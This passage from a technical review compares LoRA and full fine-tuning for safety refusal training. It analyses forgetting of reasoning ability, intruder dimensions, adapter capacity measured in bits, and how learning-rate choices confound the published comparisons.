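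The type of training data also affects the overlap, so random initialization is probably not the whole explanation. Mou and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 finance examples and 4,000 coding examples. These adapters overlapped more with the model's main directions than those trained on refusals, and did more damage to its general performance.

The result also depends on the number of directions compared. The overlap was near zero when that number was at or below the adapter's rank, but rose sharply above it. The extra directions have essentially zero strength, so they don't affect the model. Random directions would overlap with the main ones only at chance level, so the jump probably comes from rounding errors in the stored weights. Similar errors could inflate the overlap for full fine-tuning, because its updates were smaller and easier to distort. A limit of eight directions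 is also restrictive for full fine-tuning. For example, if an update has a stable rank of 40, its eight strongest directions make up at most 20% of its squared size.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a much smaller difference. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-4 LoRA on their 14-billion-parameter model, using the same learning rate for both and measuring overlap on the input and output sides. Overlap was lower with LoRA in most types of matrix, but sometimes only slightly. The large gap Mou and colleagues found may therefore depend on their measure or their training settings.

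If overlap causes forgetting, removing it should help. *OPLoRA* (2025) prevents overlap during training by making the update avoid the original matrix's strongest directions on both sides. Xue and Mirzasoleiman instead removed it after training, by deleting the part of a LoRA update that fell along the 64 strongest directions. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up the rest of the update to compensate. The adjusted model did better than ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one coding test and slightly worse on another. These gains are too small and uneven to give the theory much support, though LoRA had reduced the model's reasoning ability only a little, which left little to recover. Deleting the overlapping part of a full update and checking whether the lost reasoning returned would be more informative.

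The theory also has a gap. An update cannot avoid every direction that the original matrix uses, since trained weight matrices respond at least weakly to nearly all inputs. Avoiding the 8 or 64 strongest directions protects other abilities only if those abilities depend mainly on them.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, argue that LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning on safety because safety-related directions are entangled with unrelated concepts, which makes the right ones hard for ordinary LoRA to find. They chose the adapter's starting directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's representations into more interpretable features. On Gemma-2-9B, their adapter gave safe answers up to 99.6% of the time, 7.4 percentage points more than full fine-tuning. If they are right,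 the choice of directions can matter more than the number of trainable weights.

### A linear model of forgetting

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also prove results about forgetting in a much simpler setting, where the model is a single matrix W. The model has already learned an old task, which stands for reasoning, and must now learn a new one, which stands for safety.

Each task has its own set of input directions, called its subspace, and the two subspaces are at right angles. An input consists of a signal inside the task's subspace and weaker random noise outside it. The correct output depends only on the signal and equals what a target matrix Θ would produce from it. The average loss on a task is

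L(W) = s²‖P(W − Θ)‖² + σ²‖(I − P)W‖²,

where s is the scale of the signal, σ is the scale of the noise, and P keeps only the part of a matrix that acts on the task's subspace. The first term is the error on the signal. The second is the error from weights that respond to noise. Xue and Mirzasoleiman scale the tasks so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C. A loss of C on the old task therefore means that the model does no better than if it had never learned it.

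Training starts with W equal to the old task's target, Θ_old. The old weights don't help with the new task, but noise in the new task's inputs falls partly along the old task's directions, so the old weights turn that noise into errors. Full fine-tuning lowers the new loss by fitting the new signal and shrinking the old weights. If it runs until the loss stops falling, W equals Θ_new, the loss on the new task is zero, and the loss on the old task is at least C. Without noise, gradient descent would leave the old weights unchanged, and the model would forget nothing.

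LoRA can change only r directions. Suppose the new task needs r_new of them. The lowest loss comes from using r_new directions to fit the new task and the surplus, Δ = r − r_new, to cancel the Δ strongest parts of the old weights. The old task's loss is then at most

C × Δ / intdim(Θ_old),

plus a small term from noise. Here intdim, the intrinsic dimension, is the stable rank of the old task's target. The bound holds because each cancelled part has a squared strength of at most σ₁², and dividing σ₁² by the sum of all the squared strengths gives 1/intdim.

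For example, a rank-8 adapter learning a task that needs one direction has a surplus of 7. In their simulations, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used old tasks with intrinsic dimensions of 118.5, 15.5 and 1.2. With a surplus of 7, the bound is about 6% of C for the first task and 45% for the second. For the third, even a surplus of 1 allows a loss of 83% of C. In that simulation, no rank gave good results on both the old and the new task.

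Too low a rank limits how well the adapter can learn the new task. The new task's loss is at least C(1 − r/intdim(Θ_new)), so a rank-8 adapter could not reduce it below 80% of C if the task had an intrinsic dimension of 40. LoRA should therefore work best when the new task needs few directions and the old one uses many. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that safety needs few directions and reasoning uses many, though they did not measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning.

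They tested the prediction by safety-training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. They attribute this to instruction following being a simpler ability with fewer dimensions. But Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on larger chat models, so the model's size or the choice of benchmarks could explain the failure equally well.

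### Stopping before the old task is gone

The theorem about full fine-tuning describes training that continues until the loss stops falling, but the same setup also gives the loss at every earlier step. With step size η, each gradient descent step multiplies the remaining error on the new task by 1 − 2ηs² and the old weights by 1 − 2ησ².

Suppose both tasks have a signal scale of 1 and noise of 0.1, and the step size is 0.25. Each step then halves the error on the new task but shrinks the old weights by only 0.5%. The table follows from these two rates.

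| Steps | Old weights remaining (%) | New task's loss (% of C) | Old task's loss from shrinking (% of C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 101 | 0 |
| 20 | 90.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 60.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 |
| 500 | 8.2 | less than 0.01 | 84.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | less than 0.01 | 98.7 |

After 20 steps, the model has learned the new task and lost only about 1% of C on the old one. Noise in the old task's inputs adds about another 1%, which a LoRA model would also incur. Nearly all the forgetting happens later, as training removes the last 0.8% of C from the new task's loss. Full fine-tuning that stops at step 20 can forget less than a rank-8 adapter trained to convergence, for which the bound was 6% of C in the most favourable of the three cases. In this model, training length matters at least as much as the rank restriction.

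Real models can forget much faster. Huang and colleagues' model lost about half its reasoning accuracy in five passes through 1,000 refusals. The linear model could forget that fast with stronger noise. At a noise scale of 0.5, the old task loses 87% of C within the same 20 steps. The linear model would also forget quickly if the two tasks shared input directions, because the first steps towards the new task would overwrite the old one. Refusals and reasoning problems probably share some of these directions, since both begin with reading a request in ordinary language.

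Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested after each epoch, which took 125 steps (1,000 examples in batches of eight). The best place to stop may have come before their first checkpoint. Testing safety and reasoning every few steps could show whether early stopping would help.

### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also cause forgetting in a way that full fine-tuning mostly does not. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the SVD of each weight matrix before and after training. They found that some of the ten strongest directions in LoRA models were unlike any direction in the original matrix, and called these "intruder dimensions". A new direction can have a low cosine similarity with every original direction even though the originals span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction spread evenly over all the originals has a cosine similarity of 0.016 with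 each.

The experiments used LLaMA2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on mathematics or code, and RoBERTa-base models trained for the study on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruder dimensions. LoRA produced them in LLaMA2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but at rank 2,048 the mathematics model had none and closely resembled the fully tuned one.

The RoBERTa models reached about the same accuracy with both methods, but LoRA forgot less of the original training text, so its advantage does not come only from learning less. That advantage depends on the learning rate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised the rate for a rank-8 adapter, intruders and forgetting both increased, and at high rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

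They then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix to see whether intruders cause forgetting. In a rank-256 LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting the intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is strong evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. The same cut lowered accuracy much more, by 15%, in the rank-16 version of the model.

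Intruder dimensions can also accumulate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at the lowest ranks. The opposite happened to Llama's MMLU score over Mou and colleagues' three rounds of safety training. Those rounds used different jailbreaks for the same purpose, so they may have interfered with each other less than six separate tasks would.

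### Strength as well as direction

Intruders cause forgetting even though they are nearly at right angles to each of the original directions. This seems to conflict with the idea that updates at right angles to the model's main directions are harmless. The results differ partly because Mou and colleagues compared directions on the input side of the matrix, while Shuttleworth and colleagues compared directions on the output side. The effect of an update also depends on its strength. An input of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.016 along a random direction, so an update of strength 1 in that direction adds only about 0.016 to the output, while one of strength 50 adds about 0.8.

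Xie and Alanwar calculate how strong an update must be to create an intruder, using only the original matrix's singular values and assuming the update points in a random direction. Across 18 adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82% of matrices. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its matrices did just as well (83%), but this requires measuring the thresholds first and can't identify which matrices are most vulnerable.

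The calculation explains why full fine-tuning, which spread its updates over hundreds of directions, creates so few intruders. Its strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA has to fit a similar change into a few directions, so each is stronger. In a Mistral-7B model with a rank-256 adapter, 91% of the matrices had intruders. Halving the learning rate reduced this to 27% and cut the rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.71 to 1.12, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 64.6% to 68.8%.

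To separate strength from total size, Xie and Alanwar scaled up the Mistral adapter only in the matrices where they predicted intruders, and then only in the others, keeping the total size of the added update equal. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they scaled the matrices with predicted intruders, and to 39 when they scaled the others. The difference was much smaller in the same test on Qwen, where perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69 respectively, so the importance of intruders varies between models.

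The number of intruders also depends on how they are defined. Sawada and Goyal examined every direction in a matrix, not just the ten strongest, and counted a direction as new if its cosine similarity with every original direction was below 0.9. By this standard, new directions carried 94% of the total strength after full training and 96% after LoRA. They carried 97% with the adapter trained with a reward for spreading, although it caused far less forgetting than ordinary LoRA.

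A strict cosine test can find new directions where little has changed. If two directions have equal strength, a tiny update can rotate both by 45 degrees within the plane they share. Each then has a cosine of only 0.71 with the originals, although the plane hasn't changed. *VeFA* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole subspaces instead of individual directions. Sawada and Goyal's figures therefore show that the total share of new directions predicts forgetting poorly, but they don't refute the finding that strong intruders cause it.

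Intruders can't explain why full fine-tuning causes forgetting, since it creates almost none. Full updates may cause forgetting by changing directions that the model already uses, as Mou and colleagues propose, or by gradually shrinking old weights, as in the linear model. It is also unclear how much intruders matter for safety adapters, because none of these experiments involved training models on refusals. Mou and colleagues trained their safety adapters with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a twentieth of the rate in Xie and Alanwar's main experiments. At that rate, many of the updates may have been too weak to create intruders, which would help explain why those adapters did so little damage.

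## When an adapter runs out of capacity

An adapter's capacity is the amount of training information its parameters can store. An adapter that is too small for its dataset fits the data less closely than full fine-tuning does, and raising its rank narrows the gap. Researchers can therefore test for a capacity limit by training adapters of increasing rank and comparing each with a fully tuned model. Typical refusal datasets are small enough that even a rank-1 adapter should have room for them, and the few rank tests on safety data support this. When LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning in safety training, limited capacity is therefore probably not the cause.

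### Raising the rank

*How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) reports a clear capacity limit for LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B across three GLUE classification tasks. Runs below a certain rank ended with noticeably higher training losses, while runs at or above it ended with nearly identical losses, close to that of full fine-tuning.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a similar plateau after one pass through 5,000 examples. Across four pairings of model and dataset, validation loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, so the rank-8 models gave the correct token a probability up to about 1% lower in relative terms. Rank 128 improved on rank 64 by less than 0.001 nats in three pairings and did slightly worse in the fourth.

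The training settings can distort such a test. These runs kept α at 32, so the multiplier α/r fell from 4 at rank 8 to 0.25 at rank 128, and they did not retune the learning rate for each rank. This could explain part of the plateau. Biderman and colleagues found that a rank-256 adapter trained on code did much better with α = 512 than with α = 32, whatever the learning rate. But Thinking Machines got good results at high ranks with α = 32 after searching for the best learning rate at each rank.

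### Coding and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

The best-known evidence that low ranks can limit learning comes from 2024 experiments by Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming questions and answers, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured coding with HumanEval and general ability with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The multiple-choice scores came from the probabilities the model gave each option, so refusals and badly formatted answers could not lower them.

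| Training | HumanEval after 4 epochs | General ability after 4 epochs | General ability after 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.358 | 0.652 | 0.609 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.417 | 0.632 | 0.509 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.498 | 0.631 | 0.517 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.470 | 0.512 | 0.414 |

Full fine-tuning reached its best HumanEval score, 0.497, after eight epochs, when its general score had fallen to 0.446. The rank-256 adapter reached the same coding score with a general score of 0.631. Lower-rank adapters also forgot less than full fine-tuning, but they never matched its coding score. But full fine-tuning still did better than the rank-256 adapter in a more sensitive coding test with more varied sampling.

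When the training data were mathematics problems, LoRA forgot only slightly less than full fine-tuning. After 16 epochs, the general scores were 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.559 for full fine-tuning. The best GSM8K scores were 0.642 for full fine-tuning, 0.634 for LoRA at rank 256 and 0.624 at rank 64. Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off on mathematics and LoRA the better one on code.

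They also trained the model on 20 billion tokens of raw Python code, where even rank-256 LoRA fell well short of full fine-tuning. The HumanEval score was 0.263 with full fine-tuning, compared with 0.224, 0.196 and 0.162 with LoRA at ranks 256, 64 and 16. The steady improvement with rank suggests a capacity limit. But these runs used the same learning rate for both methods, and LoRA usually needs one about ten times higher, so the gap may overstate the effect of rank.

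Adapters needed much less capacity for ordinary conversation. On a mixture of 326,000 instruction examples, a rank-16 adapter matched full fine-tuning on the MT-Bench conversation test, within the margin of error, and came within half a point on MMLU (0.504 and 0.507). It did worse on GSM8K, with a best score of 0.280 against 0.324. Learning to refuse is probably more like learning a conversational style than learning mathematics, which would favour small adapters.

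Biderman and colleagues also counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the squared size of full fine-tuning's weight update in the Python runs. The count was 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, even at the earliest checkpoint. In one attention matrix it was more than 1,500 out of a possible 4,096. This is weak evidence that the task needs so many directions. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning may settle on a high-rank solution when a low-rank one also exists, and they found that adding slight random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern.

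### Learning curves from rank 1 to rank 512

In 2025, Thinking Machines tested a wider range of ranks, from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate at each. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on an instruction dataset and a dataset of worked reasoning examples, and compared losses instead of benchmark scores.

High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same learning curve. Lower ranks followed it at first and then fell behind, the lowest ranks soonest. Their loss kept decreasing, but more slowly, so an adapter short of capacity learns less from each further step rather than hitting a fixed floor. A comparison can therefore miss a capacity limit if training stops before the curves separate.

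In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines had expected this because its algorithm learns from a single reward per attempted solution, regardless of length. It estimated that each attempt provides about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each would therefore provide 320,000 bits, much less than a rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters could store.

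### Counting bits

For supervised training, the estimate depends on how many bits a parameter can store and how many bits the data contain. Thinking Machines used 2 bits per parameter, a figure from earlier experiments in which Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on synthetic data with a known amount of information.

The number of bits in a dataset can be estimated from a model's loss. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, its loss on that token is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and a compression program using the model's predictions could store the token in about one bit. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is therefore roughly the size of the compressed dataset, and an upper limit on how much a model has to store to memorize the data. Thinking Machines says about 1 bit per token is typical for language-model training data.

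Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, directly measured how much adapters store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. General knowledge doesn't help predict random tokens, so if the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must have stored the other 404 during training.

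| Model and training | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Small test model, full fine-tuning | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Small test model, LoRA rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Small test model, LoRA rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, LoRA rank 1 | 550,000 | 2.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA rank 1 | 1.15 million | 2.00 |

These results support 2 bits per parameter as a reasonable estimate of a rank-1 adapter's capacity, at least in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 adapters were still storing more when training ended, so their limits are higher. But the runs were very long by the standards of safety training. The adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B made 160 passes through its 6,400 sequences. In a run with only 20 passes, it stored about 0.5 bits per parameter.

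Learning a task can also take far less storage than memorizing random tokens. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems. Accuracy on new problems rose from 77% to about 95%, and the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have stored 4.4 million bits.

### How much room refusals need

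A safety dataset of 4,000 refusals averaging 150 tokens each contains at most about 600,000 bits, at 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and could store about 6 million bits, ten times what it needs to memorize every refusal.

This estimate rests on several assumptions:

- **Length.** SafeEdit-Train has 4,050 examples, but 150 tokens is only a plausible length for a refusal. At 600 tokens each, the total would be 2.4 million bits.
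- **Loss on responses only.** The harmful prompts add nothing to the total if the training loss does not cover them.
- **Predictability.** One bit per token is probably too high for refusals, which repeat the same phrases. The first word may cost more if the model would normally have complied. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 costs about 10 bits, but 4,000 such words would add only 40,000.
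- **Storage.** The adapter covers all the large matrices and trains for long enough to use its capacity. At the 0.5 bits per parameter that Tan and colleagues measured after 20 passes, it would still hold 1.5 million bits.

The estimate also covers only the training examples, not new jailbreaks.

A dataset can also exceed an adapter's capacity when the adapter seems large enough. The table applies the same rules to the code experiments by Biderman and colleagues, counting one bit per training token and two bits per adapter parameter.

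| Training data | Bits in data, at most | LoRA rank | Bits adapter can store | Storage divided by data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Python code | 20 billion | 256 | 1.3 billion | 0.06 | Well below full fine-tuning |
| Programming questions and answers | 73 million | 16 | 80 million | 1.1 | Well below full fine-tuning |
| Programming questions and answers | 73 million | 64 | 320 million | 4.4 | Below full fine-tuning |
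| Programming questions and answers | 73 million | 256 | 1.3 billion | 18 | Matched full fine-tuning |

The rank-64 adapter had more than four times the capacity it seemed to need, yet it scored 0.417 on HumanEval after four epochs, compared with 0.498 at rank 256. Ordinary training may use only a fraction of an adapter's capacity, or the rank-64 run may have had poor settings. In either case, a ratio of capacity to apparent need a little above 1 does not guarantee that an adapter will perform well. The rank-1 safety adapter's ratio of 10 lies between the ratios for the rank-64 run, which fell short, and the rank-256 run, which succeeded, so we can't tell from bit counting alone whether rank 1 is enough for safety.

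### Rank tests on safety data

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* has the most direct test of adapter capacity. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on DirectRefusal with LoRA at several ranks. They compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning each rank achieved at any epoch. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on AIME and was close to the best on GPQA.

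This is good evidence that plain refusals fit in a rank-1 adapter, as the bit count implies. However, DirectRefusal is an easy case because its responses are so uniform. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also used only one learning rate. They ran no jailbreak tests, so it is unclear whether a higher rank would help a model recognize disguised requests.

Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks and found that rank had only a slight effect. Very high ranks somewhat weakened the safety gain, and very low ranks reduced general ability a little more. A shortage of capacity would instead make the model less safe at low ranks. In adapters with ranks from 4 to 20, the update always had as many non-negligible singular values as its rank allowed. Training therefore used every direction available, but the similar results across ranks suggest that not all of them were necessary.

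Mou and colleagues got their best results on Qwen2.5-14B at rank 16, and they concluded that larger models need a higher rank. Capacity is unlikely to be the reason, because an adapter of the same rank has more parameters on a larger model, which has larger matrices and more layers. If capacity were the limit, the same safety data should need a lower rank on the larger model.

### Which matrices and layers matter

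An adapter's location in the model mattered more than its rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices alone did about as well as one that also covered attention. They then tried adapters on each of the three feed-forward matrices separately. In Qwen models, the up and gate projections each expand a token's list of numbers, the model multiplies the two results entry by entry, and the down projection shrinks the product to the original length.

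An adapter on the up projections alone often performed as well as adapters on all three matrices, and it gave a better trade-off on the coding tests. Adapters on the gate or down projections did worse. At rank 1, an adapter on any one of these matrices has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 parameters per layer, so the differences cannot come from parameter count. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave open why the up projection works best.

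They also restricted the up-projection adapter to 16 of the model's 48 layers. Adapting layers 17 to 32 worked as well as adapting all 48 on AIME and GPQA, and only slightly worse on coding. Adapting layers 5 to 20 or layers 25 to 40 gave clearly worse trade-offs with the same number of parameters. This fits earlier research that found directions related to harmfulness mainly in the middle layers.

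The adapter on the middle layers has about 303,000 parameters, which can store roughly 600,000 bits. The 1,000 refusals in DirectRefusal would contain at most 150,000 bits if they averaged 150 tokens. Even an adapter a tenth the size of the one in the earlier estimate would therefore have four times the capacity it needed.

### Safety training that could fill a small adapter

Developers often mix safety data with large amounts of general data. A mixture of 100,000 examples averaging 400 tokens would contain up to 40 million bits, nearly seven times what the rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B could store. If such an adapter performed worse than full fine-tuning, the general data could be the reason, even if the safety examples alone would have fit easily.

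Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, found a limit of this kind when it trained models to write clinical notes. LoRA matched full fine-tuning at most ranks and dataset sizes, but ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples with about 1,000 output tokens each. The one-bit rule puts that dataset at about 30 million bits. On a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-4 adapter could store about 24 million bits and a rank-8 adapter about 48 million, so the estimated limit falls between those ranks, consistent with Baseten's result. The close agreement is partly luck, since the rank-64 adapter in the code experiments fell short despite having far more spare capacity.

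Safety data with long written reasoning could match Baseten's largest dataset if it had 30,000 examples with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each. A set of 1,000 such examples would still be small. *SCRIBE* (2025) is weak evidence that long reasoning benefits from a higher rank. In its tests of multi-step reasoning with software tools, rank 256 gave more correct and useful answers than ranks 32 to 128 on two eight-billion-parameter models. But rank 32 was best at choosing relevant tools, and none of the data concerned safety.

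Detailed policies are the hardest case to judge, because a model might need to recall exact rules, thresholds and exceptions. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 to recall made-up phone numbers and false facts. At every rank, performance dropped as the number of items grew, and soonest at low ranks.

These adapters failed long before they should have run out of capacity. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and even at 10 bits per token, the largest contained only 200,000 bits. A rank-2 adapter on just two attention matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B could in theory store about 1.7 million bits. Back and colleagues used a fixed training setup, and longer training might have let the small adapters store more. Still, their results are a reason not to rely on the bit count when a model has to recall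 arbitrary details exactly.

Repetition also affects how much an adapter stores. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers in the training data, each containing 26.4 bits of information. After three passes over the data, a rank-4 adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times, even though it had plenty of capacity for all of them. A model could likewise fail to learn a rule that appears in only one safety example, whatever the adapter's rank.

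*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank when models learned multi-step procedures in three areas, including travel and insurance. A safety policy that tells a model to check several conditions in order would be a similar procedure. The paper attributes the gap to capacity, because even the best rank-128 approximation would capture less than half of the full update in a typical matrix. But a low-rank update can work as well as the full one without closely approximating it, as the rank-1 adapters trained on refusals showed.

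The paper's travel results also suggest that limited capacity was not the problem. As rank rose, LoRA's task-completion score fell from 3.69 to 3.64, 3.48 and 3.10. Extra capacity should not make an adapter worse at its task, so the higher-rank adapters probably trained badly or overfitted.

### When a higher rank does not help

If raising the rank leaves the gap to full fine-tuning unchanged, something other than low rank is causing the gap. The adapter may be on the wrong matrices, or training may be failing to find a good update that the adapter could represent.

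| What happens to LoRA's training loss | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| It approaches that of full fine-tuning as rank rises | The lower ranks were short of capacity |
| It matches at first, then falls behind sooner at lower ranks | The lower ranks ran out of capacity during training |
| It stays above that of full fine-tuning at every rank | Wrong matrices, unsuitable learning rate or batch size, or too few steps |
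| It gets worse as rank rises | Unstable training or a poor choice of α |

Increasing an adapter's rank cannot always make up for poor placement. Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although each had about 250 million parameters. Tan and colleagues found an even larger difference with random tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter with about 400,000 parameters stored 2.27 bits per parameter on the feed-forward matrices and 0.53 on the attention matrices. When the learning rate was three times as high, the attention adapter stored nothing, so part of the difference comes from training rather than placement.

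LoRA can also fall behind full fine-tuning when batches are large. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that the gap grew with batch size and that raising the rank did not help. The company suspects that LoRA's matrix product BA is harder to optimize than a single matrix. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown. Much of a 100-step safety run may fall within this slow early phase.

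In reinforcement learning, a high rank can even cause training to fail. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that training collapsed abruptly at high LoRA ranks when models were trained to reason with GRPO, whereas Thinking Machines saw no collapses. The paper attributes the difference to batch size, the learning-rate schedule and other settings, and concludes that there is no universal rank at which LoRA fails.

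Capacity is also unlikely to explain the largest safety gaps between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In experiments by Mou and colleagues, who used rank 8 by default, models trained with LoRA let through more jailbreaks than fully fine-tuned ones. A rank-8 adapter on all of Qwen2.5-7B's large matrices has about 20 million parameters and can store about 40 million bits, while the refusals contain about 600,000 bits by the earlier estimate. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, a rank-64 adapter fell well short of full fine-tuning. An adapter of that rank could store about 320 million bits on a model the size of Qwen2.5-7B, while the 800 training responses would contain at most 800,000 bits if they averaged 1,000 tokens. Better adapter placement, a different learning rate or more training steps would be more likely than a higher rank to narrow these gaps.

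## Whether the gap comes from the method or the training settings

Much of the forgetting that researchers attribute to full fine-tuning may come from high learning rates. In five comparisons on ordinary tasks, lowering the learning rate and batch size removed at least 81% of the forgetting, usually with little harm to the new skill. The main safety experiments compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at only one learning rate each, so their results don't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate. High learning rates can't explain everything, though, because some of the worst losses occurred at a very low rate.

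### The ten-to-one ratio

Thinking Machines searched for the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning on 14 Llama and Qwen models, using one instruction dataset. It then fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from a model's family and its width, which is the number of values that represent each token. The best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning, whatever the width. The company also found a ratio of about ten in reinforcement learning.

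Nobody at the company could explain the ratio. A simple derivation predicts that it equals the width divided by 2α, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and an α of 32. The best ratio also seems to be higher in short runs, where a higher learning rate compensates for LoRA's slow start. It is around 15 for runs of fewer than about 100 steps, though the evidence is anecdotal.

The ratio assumes an α of 32. Early in training, the size of LoRA's update is proportional to α times the learning rate, so an adapter with an α of 16 needs about twice the learning rate to get early updates of the same size.

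Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, a guide for users of its training service, warns that people often keep their old learning rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA. In a safety experiment, this mistake would make LoRA seem to cause less forgetting than it does, because an adapter that has learned less will usually have forgotten less. It could also make LoRA look worse at learning to refuse.

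### Learning rates in the safety experiments

| Experiment | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mou and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 |
| Qi and colleagues | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |

Mou and colleagues used the recommended ratio of ten, but they fixed both rates instead of searching for the best ones, so both could still be too high or too low.

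Qi and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and in a run that short the best learning rate for LoRA may be closer to 15 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. If their rate for full fine-tuning was right, LoRA's should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴, six times the rate they used. That would help explain why LoRA fell so far short of full fine-tuning's safety gain. If LoRA's rate was right instead, full fine-tuning ran at six times its best rate, which could have added to its loss of general ability. We can't determine from the ratio alone which rate was wrong.

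In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, both methods used the same learning rate, and LoRA had an α of 16. By the ten-to-one rule, LoRA's learning rate at that α was about 20 times too low relative to full fine-tuning's. Longer training made up for some of this. The epochs and batch sizes listed for the 7B and 8B models imply that LoRA took about four times as many steps.

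The LoRA models still became about as safe as the fully tuned ones on plain harmful requests. If such a gentle setting was enough for LoRA, full fine-tuning could probably have learned the same refusals at a much lower learning rate, and it might have kept more of its reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues also used the higher rate when they measured the safety tax, so they didn't measure how large the tax would be at 5 × 10⁻⁶.

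### Choosing settings for retention

The best evidence on lower rates comes from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, who studied full fine-tuning on tasks other than safety. They argue that researchers usually pick the settings with the best score on the new task, which can cause severe forgetting for very little extra gain. They instead chose the settings that maximized

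U = (change in new-task accuracy) + (change in average accuracy on earlier abilities).

A model that gains 30 points on the new task and loses 10 on earlier abilities has a U of 20. One that gains 28 and loses 1 has a U of 27, so it ranks higher under this rule.

They first revisited experiments where other researchers had reported severe forgetting. The table compares a high learning rate with one five to ten times lower. The lower-rate runs also used batches four to eight times smaller, which gave the model more steps in the same two epochs. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. All figures are changes in percentage points, averaged over three random seeds.

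| Model and new task | High rate: new task | High rate: earlier abilities | Low rate: new task | Low rate: earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, using software tools | +26.1 | −10.7 | +25.1 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 | −33.0 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 | −25.9 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 | −24.0 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 | −20.8 | +24.6 | −3.9 |

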